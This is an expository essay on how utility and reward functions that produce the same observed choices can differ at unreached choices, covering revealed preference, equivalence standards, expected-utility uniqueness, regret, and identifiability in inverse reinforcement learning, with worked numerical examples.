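# Utility Functions That Produce the Same Behaviour but Different Counterfactual Choices

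## Utility functions, policies and choices never faced

In decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, which are used to rank options by their expected value. Two utility functions can lead an agent to the same action in every situation it faces, yet would lead it to different actions in situations it never faces. Economists encounter this when they infer what people want from what they buy, game theorists when they ask what a player would have done at a point the game never reached, and computer scientists when they try to infer a goal from a record of someone's actions.

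An outcome is whatever a choice leads to, and its description has to include everything the agent cares about. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman says he has no preference between coffee and beer as such, but he does have one between coffee with cereal at seven in the morning and beer at that same breakfast. Once outcomes are described fully enough, the agent can rank them, and a utility function records the ranking. Hausman pictures a woman who lists her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and equally good ones on the same row, and then numbers the rows so that higher rows get higher numbers. Those numbers are utilities, which do not measure pleasure or usefulness and are not something the woman tries to collect.

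Most actions have uncertain outcomes, so decision theorists treat an action as a lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A sure outcome is a lottery with one possible result. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Hausman's example is Amy, who sees a lost dog and wonders whether to approach it. She thinks there is a 0.6 chance that she gets the dog back to its owner, a 0.3 chance that it runs off, and a 0.1 chance that it bites her and then runs off. For illustration, suppose that returning the dog has a utility of 10 for her, that its running off has a utility of 0, the same as walking past, and that a bite has a utility of −50. Approaching then has an expected utility of 6 + 0 − 5 = 1, so she should approach. If a bite has a utility of −80 instead, the sum is −2 and she should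 walk past, even though she still ranks the outcomes in the same order.

The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order, and choices between lotteries give those sizes meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains this with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok gets 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. If she were instead indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 1/10 chance of Cardiff and a 9/10 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok would get 0.1.

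### Policies and histories

Choices often come in sequence, and then a ranking of single options is not enough. A history is the sequence of observations and actions up to a point of choice. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, at every history. Suppose a commuter looks out of the window each morning, cycles if the sky is dry and takes the bus if it is wet. Under this policy, a dry sky and a wet sky both have positive probability, so both are reached histories, and the wet sky counts as reached even on a day that happens to be dry. The history "saw a wet sky, set off by bicycle anyway" has probability zero, so it is unreached. A complete policy still has to give an action there, such as pressing on or turning back.

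Game theorists include choices never faced in what they call a strategy. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, defines a strategy as a function that assigns an action to every history at which it is the player's turn to move, including histories that the strategy itself rules out. In one of his small game trees, a player moves first and may move again after her opponent replies, but one of her two opening actions ends the game at once. With two actions at each point, she has four strategies. Two of them end the game immediately and differ only in what she would do at the later move she never reaches. Osborne concedes that "strategy" is a poor word for this, since in ordinary speech it means a plan of action, which would not cover moves that the plan itself rules out. He also shows that when all players follow their strategies, the course of the game depends only on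 their plans of action.

Osborne suggests that the extra entries cover mistakes. The player plans to end the game at once, but if she continues it by mistake, the entries describe what she is disposed to do next. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, offer another reading, in which the entries describe the other players' beliefs about what she would do if she departed from her plan. Only the mistake reading applies directly to an agent acting alone, though an outside observer may well hold similar beliefs about that agent.

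### One act, three utility functions

The following small tree will serve as an example throughout. An agent at a first point may take A, which ends the matter, or move on to a second point, where it must take either B or C. Consider three utility functions for this agent:

| Utility function | A | B | C | Choice at the first point | Choice at the second point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 10 | 6 | 0 | A | B |
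| V | 10 | 0 | 6 | A | C |
| W | 10 | 4 | 0 | A | B |

An agent can solve such a tree by starting at the last choice point. At the second point, an agent with U would take B and get 6, an agent with V would take C and also get 6, and an agent with W would take B and get 4. Moving on is therefore worth 6, 6 or 4, while A is worth 10 in every case, so all three agents take A. An observer sees them all make the same choice, and none of them reaches the second point.

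If the observer assumes that the agent knows the tree and would choose well at the second point, they can infer from the act that A is at least as good for this agent as B and as C. They still can't infer how B and C compare with each other, and V differs from U and W on that comparison.

### The tree as a Markov decision process

Much of the literature on inferring goals from behaviour uses a model called a Markov decision process, or MDP. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, build it from a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the starting state, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, a reward function and a discount factor. Since the next state depends only on the current state and action, a policy in an MDP can go by the state alone and ignore how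 the agent got there. The reward function attaches a number to each single transition. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later, so that a whole trajectory is worth

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 5 now and a reward of 10 one step later have a discounted sum of 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. This sum acts as the utility of the trajectory. The value function gives, for each state, the expected discounted sum from that state onwards under a given policy.

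The tree can be written in this form. Taking A earns a reward of 10, moving on earns nothing, and B and C earn 6 and 0, as in U. With γ = 0.9, moving on and then taking B is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 from the first point, so A remains the best action. Suppose two policies both take A at the first point, but one would take B at the second point and the other would take C. Their value functions differ at the second point, where they are 6 and 0, but both equal 10 at the first point. The usual overall score of a policy averages the value function over starting states only, so both policies score 10.

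In the vocabulary of Skalse and colleagues, the second point is reachable, because some sequence of possible moves leads there from the start, but the agent's policy does not visit it. The distinction matters for data. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, describes the observer's material as a log of states, actions and next states, with the rewards missing. Each pair of state s and action a turns up in the log in proportion to its discounted frequency,

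d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s and takes a at time t).

If an agent always takes A, this frequency is zero for B and zero for C at the second point, so even a log of ten million entries would include neither choice.

### Actual and counterfactual choices

An actual choice is one the agent makes in a situation it faces, and a counterfactual choice is one it would make in a situation it does not face. This distinction differs slightly from the one between reached and unreached histories. On a dry Tuesday, the commuter's choice for wet mornings is counterfactual, but that history is reached on other days, and an observer who comes back often enough will see her take the bus. What she would do after setting off by bicycle on a wet morning is counterfactual every day, because she always takes the bus when it is wet.

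Economists have met the same distinction when trying to do without unobservable preferences. The simplest version of revealed preference theory defines what a person prefers by what the person chooses. Hausman objects that people would then have no preferences among options they never had to choose between, and that economics needs such preferences. Preference could instead be defined by what people would choose if they faced the choice. Hausman answers that we can predict hypothetical choices but can't observe them. His example is King Charles, who has no say in whether the United States stays in NATO. How Charles would decide if it were up to him is no easier to observe than what he prefers, and predicting his decision also requires knowing what he believes. If one button kept the country in NATO and another took it out, the prediction would depend on which button he thought did which.

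A utility function nonetheless ranks all the outcomes, so it predicts a choice (or a tie) for every set of options the agent could be offered, including sets it never faces. With three outcomes, four sets call for a choice: A or B, A or C, B or C, and all three together. Agents with U and V both take A whenever it is available, but when the options are just B and C, an agent with U takes B and an agent with V takes C. Saying that an agent has one of these utility functions is therefore a claim about all four situations, and in the case of the tree it is based on only one act.

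A utility function also makes the four answers depend on one another. If they were independent, there would be 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible combinations. Only six of these match a utility function without ties, one for each way of ordering three outcomes. An agent that takes A over B, B over C, and C over A matches none of the six. An observer can therefore use a utility function to infer choices in one situation from choices in another, but only as far as the observed choices settle the order.

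A utility function over A, B and C treats the choice between B and C at the second point of the tree the same as a direct offer of B or C with no earlier choice. This assumes that the agent does not care how it came to face the choice. If it does care, "B after passing up A" and "B offered outright" are different outcomes, and each needs its own utility.

### Why an observer cares

The ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. Skalse and colleagues point out that it is often unnecessary to find the true reward function, because every candidate that fits the data may lead to the same result in a given application. Someone who only wants to know what the agent in the tree will do tomorrow, with the tree unchanged, can use any of U, V and W and correctly predict A.

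Observers usually want more than that. Kang's examples of people with reason to infer rewards from logged decisions include a marketing analyst who studies customers' coupon redemptions and purchases to predict how they will respond to a new offer, which by definition is not in the log. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) treats such forecasts as counterfactual policies, which describe how the same agent would behave after an intervention on its choice environment. In the tree, the simplest intervention is to withdraw A. The agent must then move on, and the prediction is B under U and W but C under V. Watching the agent take A a thousand times gives an observer no better basis for this prediction than watching it once, because the prediction depends entirely on how the agent ranks B and C, which its choice of A does not reveal.

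The tree raises three questions. The first is in what sense U, V and W are equivalent. All three lead to the same act, but V leads to a different choice from U and W at the second point, and U and W differ once the agent has to choose between lotteries. The second question is what evidence could distinguish them, since more of the same log cannot. It might come from changing the options, asking the agent, or a tremble, a small probability of acting otherwise than intended, which would occasionally bring the agent to the second point. The third question is whether rationality requires a good choice at a point the agent never reaches. An agent with U whose policy is to take A, and to take C if it ever reaches the second point, has an expected utility of 10, the highest any policy can give. Taking C would clearly be a mistake according to U, but this doesn't lower the agent's utility as long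 as it follows the policy, because it never reaches that point.

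## Degrees of equivalence and the expected-value test

Agents with U, V and W all take A in the tree, but whether that makes the three functions equivalent depends on what counts as the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues give a general method for defining equivalence between reward functions. They choose something that can be computed from a reward function, such as its set of optimal policies or its ranking of trajectories, and count two reward functions as equivalent if the computation gives the same result for both. One such standard of equivalence is stricter than another if every pair of functions that meets it also meets the other, but not vice versa. The method works equally well for utility functions.

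### Five standards of sameness

The weakest standard is the same realised act, meaning what the agent did on one occasion. Two commuters who both cycle on a dry Tuesday meet it, even if one would also cycle in the rain and the other would take the bus. They fail a stricter standard, the same action at every reached history, because they also face wet mornings. U, V and W meet both standards, since their agents only ever reach the first point of the tree. An even stricter standard is the same action at every history, reached or not. U and W meet it, but V matches neither, because an agent with V would take C at the second point.

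All of these standards depend on the tree. A standard that doesn't depend on it requires two functions to produce the same choice from every set of sure outcomes. Two functions can fail this standard even if they agree at every point of a tree. Suppose X gives A, B and C the utilities 4, 10 and 0, and Y gives them 0, 10 and 4. Agents with X and Y both move on and take B, so they reach both points and make the same choice at each. But if they were offered only A or C, a choice that isn't in the tree, the agent with X would take A and the agent with Y would take C.

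Two utility functions meet the strictest standard if they lead to the same choice between every two lotteries. The table applies all five standards to U and three other functions, including 2U + 3, which doubles each of U's numbers and adds 3.

| Standard | U and V | U and W | U and 2U + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same realised act | yes | yes | yes |
| Same action at every reached history | yes | yes | yes |
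| Same action at every history | no | yes | yes |
| Same choice from every set of sure outcomes | no | yes | yes |
| Same choice between every two lotteries | no | no | yes |

Agreement on sure outcomes guarantees agreement at every history only if the tree involves no chance. Suppose the second point offered B or a coin toss between A and C. U and W rank the sure outcomes alike, but their agents would choose differently there, for reasons explained in the coin-toss example below. Agreement on lotteries guarantees agreement at every history in any tree, because following a policy from any history onwards amounts to taking a lottery over outcomes.

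### Ties

None of the agents so far has faced a tie. Let T give A, B and C the utilities 6, 6 and 0. An agent with T does equally well by taking A or by moving on to take B, so T has optimal policies of both kinds, while every optimal policy for U takes A at the first point. U and T therefore share an optimal policy but have different sets of optimal policies. If the agent with T always breaks the tie in favour of A, an observer will never be able to distinguish it from an agent with U.

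Sharing at least one optimal policy is too weak a relation to be an equivalence, because it isn't transitive. A constant utility function gives every outcome the same number, so it makes every policy optimal. It therefore shares an optimal policy with U and with −U, which reverses U's preferences. But U and −U share none, since an agent with −U would move on and take C.

Dean describes the same problem with recorded choices in *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*. If the observer sees one pick from each set and assumes only that it was among the best options, any record is consistent with utility maximisation, because all the options might have the same utility. Dean's main theorem instead uses a record of every option the person would be happy to take from each set, though Dean concedes that such records are hard to get. Randomness in the agent's choices can help. Skalse and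 colleagues show that a policy that takes every optimal action with positive probability carries as much information about the reward function as the full set of optimal policies. Below, two functions lead to the same choice only if they give the same set of best options, including ties.

### What sure outcomes leave open

Choices among sure outcomes determine only the order of the utilities. Dean states that two utility functions lead to the same choices from every set if and only if one is a strictly increasing transformation of the other, which means that some rule that always turns larger numbers into larger numbers converts one into the other. In Dean's example, one function assigns 3 to Jaffa Cakes, 2 to a Kit Kat and 1 to Lays crisps. Another assigns them 100, 10 and −100 and leads to the same choices. A function with the values 4, 2 and 3 doesn't, because it ranks the crisps above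 the Kit Kat.

Dean adds that it would be pointless to test whether a Kit Kat has twice the utility of the crisps. If the choices fit utility maximisation at all, some of the functions that fit them make this true and others make it false. Likewise, the rule that sends 10 to 10, 6 to 4 and 0 to 0 converts U into W, so we cannot distinguish U from W by any choice among A, B and C themselves.

### The coin toss

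A lottery can distinguish U from W. If a fair coin decides between A and C, the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 under both functions. B is worth 6 under U and 4 under W, so an agent choosing between B and the toss takes B if it has U and the toss if it has W.

Whether a lottery distinguishes the two agents depends on its odds. A lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise has an expected utility of 10p under both functions. The agent with U prefers it to B when p is above 0.6, and the agent with W does when p is above 0.4. An experimenter who offered only p = 0.3 and p = 0.7 would see the two agents make the same choices.

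What the coin toss compares is the gaps between utilities. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, set out the algebra. Suppose someone prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of y or x. In expected utilities,

½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(y) + ½u(x),

which rearranges to

u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z).

If w is A, x and y are both B, and z is C, the toss beats B exactly when the gap in utility between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C. These gaps are 4 and 6 under U, and 6 and 4 under W, so the toss beats B only under W.

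Many economists after the Second World War took such gaps to measure strength of preference. On this interpretation, an agent with W prefers A to B more than it prefers B to C. One can accept everything the lottery choices show about U and W without accepting this interpretation, though Baccelli and Mongin are cautiously sympathetic to the idea that choices can support it.

Even a coin toss can be hard to arrange, because the odds that matter are the ones the agent believes in. Baccelli and Mongin recount how Davidson, Suppes and Siegel, in experiments from the 1950s, looked for an event that their subjects would treat as an even chance. The subjects seemed to care whether a coin landed heads or tails and whether a die came up odd or even, so the experimenters eventually engraved the meaningless syllables "ZEJ" and "ZOJ" on the faces of a die.

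U and 2U + 3 rank all lotteries the same way. The second function gives A, B and C the values 23, 15 and 3, so the coin toss is worth 13 and B is worth 15. For any lottery, the expected value of 2U + 3 is twice the expected value of U, plus 3, and doubling two numbers and adding 3 to each doesn't change which is larger.

### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result

The function 2U + 3 is a positive affine transformation of U because it multiplies U by a positive number and adds a constant. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem implies that these are the only transformations that leave every choice between lotteries unchanged. As Baccelli and Mongin present it, the theorem has an existence part and a uniqueness part. If a person's ranking of lotteries satisfies certain axioms, some utility function on outcomes reproduces the ranking by expected value. Another utility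 function reproduces the same ranking if and only if it is a positive affine transformation of the first.

For finitely many outcomes, the uniqueness part has a short proof, which also shows how to find a pair of lotteries that two utility functions rank differently.

*Let u and v be two non-constant utility functions on the same n outcomes. They rank all lotteries alike if and only if v = au + b for some number a > 0 and some number b. If they do not, there are two lotteries such that u ranks one strictly above the other and v ranks them strictly the other way.*

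One direction follows from the same argument as for 2U + 3. If v = au + b with a > 0, the expected value of v is a times the expected value of u, plus b, so the order of any two lotteries stays the same.

For the other direction, start from the lottery that gives each outcome probability 1/n and move some probability around. Record the move as a list of changes d₁, …, dₙ, which must sum to zero because the probabilities still have to sum to one. Since every outcome starts with positive probability, any such move is possible if it is small enough. It changes the expected value of u by

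u·d = u₁d₁ + … + uₙdₙ,

and the expected value of v by v·d. The task is to find a move that makes u·d positive and v·d negative.

Adding a constant to u does not affect u·d, because the changes sum to zero. We can therefore subtract from each function its average over the outcomes, then divide the result by its length (the square root of the sum of squares), which is not zero because neither function is constant. The resulting functions, û and v̂, each sum to zero and have length 1. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) use the same normalization in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* to pick a single representative for each expected-utility preference.

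Now let d = û − v̂, which sums to zero as required. Write c for û·v̂. Since both lists have length 1, û·û = v̂·v̂ = 1, and so

û·d = 1 − c and v̂·d = c − 1.

For two lists of length 1, c is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if they are the same list. If û and v̂ differ, then c is less than 1, so adding a small positive multiple of d to the starting lottery gives a second lottery with a strictly higher expected value of u and a strictly lower expected value of v. If û and v̂ are the same, then v minus its average is a positive multiple of u minus its average, so v is a positive affine transformation of u.

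The recipe gives the coin toss again when applied to U and W. After subtracting their averages, 16/3 and 14/3, the two lists have the same length. The difference û − v̂ is then proportional to (−1, 2, −1), which means moving equal amounts of probability from A and C to B. Starting from a one-third chance of each outcome, moving 0.1 from A and 0.1 from C to B raises the expected value of U by 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 and lowers that of W by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. For U and V, the direction is proportional to (0, 1, −1), which moves probability from C to B, the two outcomes that they rank in opposite orders.

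The proof uses only lotteries close to the even lottery, so a small region of lotteries is enough to distinguish any two functions that are not equivalent. Chambers and colleagues also note that an experimenter could restrict the choices to a small region and still infer an expected-utility preference over all lotteries.

A separating pair exists only if both functions are non-constant. A constant function ranks no lottery strictly above another, so it can't strictly reverse U's ranking of any pair, even when it isn't equivalent to U.

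The result also depends on the rule of taking expected values. Baccelli and Mongin stress that if a ranking of lotteries follows expected utility, it also follows any increasing function of expected utility, such as its exponential. Squaring also preserves the ranking for U, because none of its values is negative: the squared expected utility is 36 for B and 25 for the coin toss, so B still ranks higher. But squaring the utilities before taking the expected value gives 36 for B and 50 for the toss, which reverses the choice. Uniqueness up to a positive affine transformation therefore applies to the numbers attached to the outcomes, and it depends on the assumption that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected value.

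### Regret

Two utility functions are either equivalent or not, but some failures of equivalence are worse than others. Regret measures how bad a failure is. In a given decision problem, a policy's regret according to U is the highest expected utility that any policy could achieve minus the expected utility of this one. If an agent has V when its utility function ought to be U, the failure is measured by the regret, according to U, of a policy that is optimal for V. If V has several optimal policies, the measure uses the one with the highest regret.

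In the original tree this regret is zero, since A is also the best choice by U. If A is withdrawn, an agent with V takes C, which is worth 0 by U when an option worth 6 was available, so the regret is 6. The regret rises to 8 if the agent is instead offered a choice between C for certain and an even chance of A or B. The agent takes C because V values it at 6 and the lottery at only 5, but by U the lottery is worth 8 and C is worth 0.

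An agent that maximises W can never lose as much by U. U exceeds W by 2 at B and equals it at A and C, so the expected value of U − W is between 0 and 2 for every lottery. No policy has a higher expected value of W than the agent's, so another policy can do better by U only if it has a higher expected value of U − W. The regret is therefore at most 2 in every decision problem with these outcomes. It gets close to 2 when the agent chooses between B and a lottery with a 0.41 chance of A and a 0.59 chance of C. The agent chooses the lottery, because its expected value by W is 4.1 and B's is 4, and loses 1.9 by U.

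The same argument works for any two utility functions u and v. The regret by u of a policy that is optimal for v is at most the largest value of u − v minus its smallest value. The bound is useful only if the two functions are on comparable scales. For U and 2U + 3, the bound is 10, although the true regret is always zero. Regret also depends on the scale of the function used to measure it, so any regret by 2U + 3 is twice the regret by U.

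With this definition, a non-constant v has zero regret, measured by u, in every decision problem if and only if v is a positive affine transformation of u. If v is not such a transformation, the separating pair of lotteries is a decision problem with positive regret.

### Finite data

Real observers see only a finite number of choices. In the three-outcome example this matters little, provided the observer knows that the agent maximises expected utility and ranks A above B above C. Fix the utility of A at 10 and C at 0. If the agent chooses B over a lottery with a 0.5 chance of A and otherwise C, but rejects B when the chance of A is 0.7, the utility of B lies between 5 and 7. Each further question at the midpoint halves this interval, so after ten further questions it is about 0.002 wide. By the bound above, acting on any value in that interval would reduce the agent's expected utility by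 at most about 0.002 in any decision problem.

More data does not always bring an estimate closer to the truth, as Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2018) show in *Preference Identification*. In their simplest case, the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the subject always prefers the larger number. The experimenter offers pairs of fractions that lie strictly between 0 and 1. If the experimenter could see the choices from all such pairs, any continuous preference (one without sudden jumps) that agreed with them would have to rank 1 at least as high as 0. After any finite number of pairs, however, some continuous preference fits every choice so far and ranks 0 strictly above 1.

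Their later paper, *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, gives an explicit construction of the same kind. The estimated utility is 1 at the option 0, falls linearly to 0 at the option 1/k, and then rises linearly back to 1 at the option 1. If a finite experiment never offers 0, the experimenter can choose k large enough that 1/k is below the smallest option offered. Larger numbers then have higher utility among all the options offered, so the estimate fits every choice. But it ranks 0 equal to 1 as the best option, when the subject likes 0 least. With more data, the low point only moves closer to 0. As k grows, the estimates approach a preference that is indifferent between 0 and every other option. Whatever the subject's preference, an experimenter could pick estimates that fit every choice and still converge to indifference among all the options.

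The set of candidate preferences is too permissive, so Chambers and colleagues restrict it in two ways. Each candidate must be locally strict: whenever it ranks x at least as high as y, there must be options x′ and y′, arbitrarily close to x and y, such that it ranks x′ strictly above y′. This rules out thick regions of indifference. The set must also be closed, so that a sequence of candidates can't converge to something outside it, which is what the estimates with the dip do. A third condition is that the experiment's options must eventually come close to every possible alternative, and the subject must eventually choose between every pair of those options. A log of the agent in the tree fails this condition because it never includes a choice between B and C.

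Under these conditions and a technical one on the space of options, any sequence of candidates that fit the growing data converges to a single preference. If the subject's own preference is among the candidates, the sequence converges to it. This holds even though picking x over y shows only that the subject finds x at least as good as y. Non-constant expected-utility preferences over finitely many prizes satisfy the restrictions on candidates, which is why the interval for B could shrink so reliably.

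In *Preference Identification*, Chambers and colleagues rely on a more intuitive restriction, monotonicity. If everyone agrees that more is better, as with money or amounts of ordinary goods, the experimenter can discard any estimate that violates this, including the estimate with the dip. But monotonicity requires agreement about which outcomes are better, and this is missing when people choose among lotteries over places at different schools, because families rank the schools differently.

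Utility estimates can represent the preference exactly at every stage and still converge to a function that doesn't represent it. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) give an example in *Recovering Utility*. Their estimate is the true utility function divided by k, plus whatever constant keeps the length of the list at 1. With U and k = 1,000, this gives A, B and C utilities of about 0.582, 0.578 and 0.572. These numbers are a positive affine transformation of U, so they rank every lottery correctly. But as k grows, all three approach 0.577, and the resulting constant function represents indifference among all lotteries.

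Fixing the scale properly solves this problem. Setting the length to 1 is not enough, because a large added constant can still make the differences negligible. Subtracting the average first, as in the proof above, prevents this. For lotteries over amounts of money within a fixed range, Chambers and colleagues set the utility of the smallest amount to 0 and that of the largest to 1. They then prove, for a broad class of monotone preferences that includes expected utility, that the estimated utilities converge to the true utility whenever the estimated preferences converge to the true preferences.

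People also make mistakes, so there may be no preference in the class that fits all their choices. In the 2019 paper, the experimenter draws the pairs at random and picks the preference that contradicts the fewest observed choices. This estimate converges to the true preference under similar conditions, as long as the subject is more likely than not to choose the better option whenever one is strictly better. For three prizes, if the probability of a correct choice stays above some fixed level greater than one half, the upper bound on the number of choices needed grows with the inverse sixteenth power of the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 65,536. An experimenter who can choose the questions, as in the search for the value of B, may need far fewer choices.

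## What observed actions leave undetermined

An experimenter who chooses the questions can measure the utility of B as precisely as they like, but someone who only watches an agent in its usual surroundings sees only the choices that come up there. Even unlimited data of this kind can leave much about the agent's utility function undetermined. Computer scientists call inferring a reward function from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) relates it to revealed preference and mentions uses ranging from research on animal behaviour to teaching machines by demonstration. Suppose that the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor are fixed and known to the observer, and that only the reward function is unknown.

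The running example has two states and a discount factor of 0.9. In state s₀, the agent can stay, which gives a reward of 1 and keeps it in s₀, or leave, which gives a reward of r and takes it to s₁. In s₁ it must take action x, with reward x, or action y, with reward y, and either action ends the process. Staying for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Leaving at once is worth r plus 0.9 times the larger of x and y. If r = 0, leaving is worth 4.5 whether (x, y) is (5, 1) or (1, 5), so the agent stays in both cases. The two reward functions make different actions optimal in s₁, but an observer only ever sees the agent stay in s₀.

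### Grouping reward functions by their data

To decide whether such an ambiguity matters, Skalse and colleagues use the same method as for the standards of equivalence above. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce. All reward functions with the same f form a group, and unlimited data tell an observer only which group contains the true one. If g(R) is what the observer wants to work out, the data are sufficient when

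f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions.

In the example, (5, 1) and (1, 5) are in the same group, so the data are insufficient to determine g if g is what the agent would do if placed in s₁.

Anything an observer computes from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data, so separating reward functions that produce the same data requires a different source, which sometimes helps. Skalse and colleagues show that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone if each can separate some reward functions that the other can't. They found limited opportunities for this, because most of the sources they studied have similar ambiguities as long as the environment stays fixed.

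### Three ways to change the rewards

The groups are easier to describe by the changes that keep a reward function inside its group. One such change is potential shaping. It uses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state and 0 to any state where the process has ended. The reward for going from s to s′ by action a becomes

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains γΦ(s′) when it enters s′ and loses Φ(s′) on its next step. Discounting shrinks that later loss to γΦ(s′), so the two cancel. Over a whole trajectory, the only term left is −Φ for the starting state. Every policy's value from a given state therefore falls by the same amount, and the ranking of actions there doesn't change. Skalse and colleagues credit Ng, Harada and Russell, who introduced potential shaping in 1999, with proving that it preserves optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities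 are.

For instance, suppose r = 0 and (x, y) = (5, 1) initially, and Φ is 0 at s₀ and −15 at s₁. The reward for staying is still 1, but the reward for leaving becomes 0.9 × (−15) = −13.5, and the rewards for taking x and y become 20 and 16. Leaving and taking x is worth −13.5 + 0.9 × 20 = 4.5, and leaving and taking y is worth −13.5 + 0.9 × 16 = 0.9. Both totals are the same as before, although three of the four rewards have changed.

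Another change is possible when an action has an uncertain result. Skalse and colleagues call it S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the successor state, the one the action happens to lead to. It allows any change to the rewards that preserves the average for each state and action:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′),

where both sums run over the possible successors s′. Suppose that leaving s₀ led to s₁ with probability 0.8 and to a third state with probability 0.2, and paid nothing either way. It could instead pay 1 on arrival in s₁ and −4 on arrival in the third state, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. An agent that maximises expected reward would act no differently. Rewards for transitions with probability zero can take any value at all. If the observer knows that rewards depend only on the state and the action, this kind of change is impossible.

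The third kind, an optimality-preserving transformation, is much more permissive. R₂ is such a transformation of R₁ if there is a function Ψ on states such that, for every state s and action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action in s under R₁. In other words, one can pick any new values for the states, then set the rewards so that the old optimal actions achieve those values and all other actions fall short. Since some action achieves equality in each state, Ψ(s) is the best that any action can do there. This makes Ψ the optimal value function for R₂, and the actions that achieve it are the optimal ones.

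In the earlier example of (5, 1) with r = 0, the optimal actions are to stay in s₀ and take x in s₁. If Ψ remains 10 for s₀ and 5 for s₁, the condition allows any y below 5 and any r below 10 − 4.5 = 5.5. The same actions therefore remain optimal when r = 5, x = 5 and y = −1,000. Potential shaping cannot produce these rewards, because it adds the same amount to x and y and so keeps the gap between them at 4.

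### What an optimal policy reveals

Skalse and colleagues prove that knowing every optimal action in every state, including states the agent never visits, determines the reward function only up to optimality-preserving transformations. In the example, an observer with this knowledge who also knows that staying gives a reward of 1 would learn only that x is greater than y and that r + 0.9x is less than 10.

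This is enough to reproduce the agent's policy, but not to rank the alternatives to it. Skalse and Abate show that, except in environments with one state and two actions, there are always reward functions with the same optimal policies that rank other policies differently. For example, U and W from the first tree both make it optimal to take A at the first point and B at the second, but they rank two worse policies differently. One policy moves on and takes B. The other tosses a coin between A and moving on, and takes C if it moves on. The first scores 6 under U and 4 under W, while the second scores 5 under both.

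Real observers usually have only trajectories, which show what the agent does in the states it visits. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent takes every optimal action with positive probability, its trajectories determine the reward function up to a looser kind of optimality-preserving transformation. This transformation must still satisfy the inequality for Ψ everywhere and preserve the optimal actions in visited states. In unvisited states, the set of optimal actions may be any non-empty set.

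In the example, the agent visits only s₀. If staying pays 1, the reward functions that fit are those with

r + 0.9 × max(x, y) < 10.

The agent never collects x or y, but they can be arbitrarily large only if r, the reward for leaving s₀, is low enough to compensate. If x = 20, reaching s₁ is worth 18 from s₀, so r must be below −8 for the agent to always stay. At exactly −8, leaving and staying tie, and an agent that uses all its optimal actions would sometimes leave. An observer who knows that r = 0 can infer that x and y are both below about 11.1.

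States that no sequence of actions can reach are different. Their rewards really are unconstrained, because no agent could be tempted to go there.

### What mistakes reveal

An agent that occasionally does the wrong thing gives an observer more to go on. A common model of such an agent is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of action a in state s is proportional to

exp(β A(s, a)).

Here A(s, a), the advantage, is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, minus the value of the best action in s. It is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. The number β is positive, and a larger β means fewer mistakes.

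With r = 0 and (x, y) = (5, 1), leaving s₀ has an advantage of 4.5 − 10 = −5.5. For β = 1, the probability of leaving at any given step is

e^(−5.5) / (1 + e^(−5.5)) ≈ 0.0041,

or about once in 246 decisions. The table compares this with three other reward functions that would all make an optimal agent stay for ever.

| r | (x, y) | Value of leaving | Chance of leaving at each step | Chance of x in s₁ |
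|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 1) | 4.5 | 0.41% | 98.2% |
| 0 | (1, 5) | 4.5 | 0.41% | 1.8% |
| −9 | (20, 1) | 9 | 26.9% | almost 100% |
| −13.5 | (20, 16) | 4.5 | 0.41% | 98.2% |

The agent leaves at the same rate under (5, 1) and (1, 5), because the better action in s₁ is worth 5 in both cases. Its choice after leaving distinguishes the two, because it is about 55 times as likely to choose x under (5, 1) as under (1, 5). The third reward function can be identified sooner, because under it the agent leaves about once in every four steps.

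The first and last rows are identical, and no amount of data would separate them, because their rewards differ only by potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy fixes the reward function up to potential shaping and redistribution. This is because an observer who knows β can recover the difference between two actions' advantages by taking the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities and dividing by β. In the example, this gives two numbers, 5.5 for s₀ and 4 for s₁. There are four unknown rewards, so two degrees of freedom remain, which correspond to the potential's arbitrary values at s₀ and s₁.

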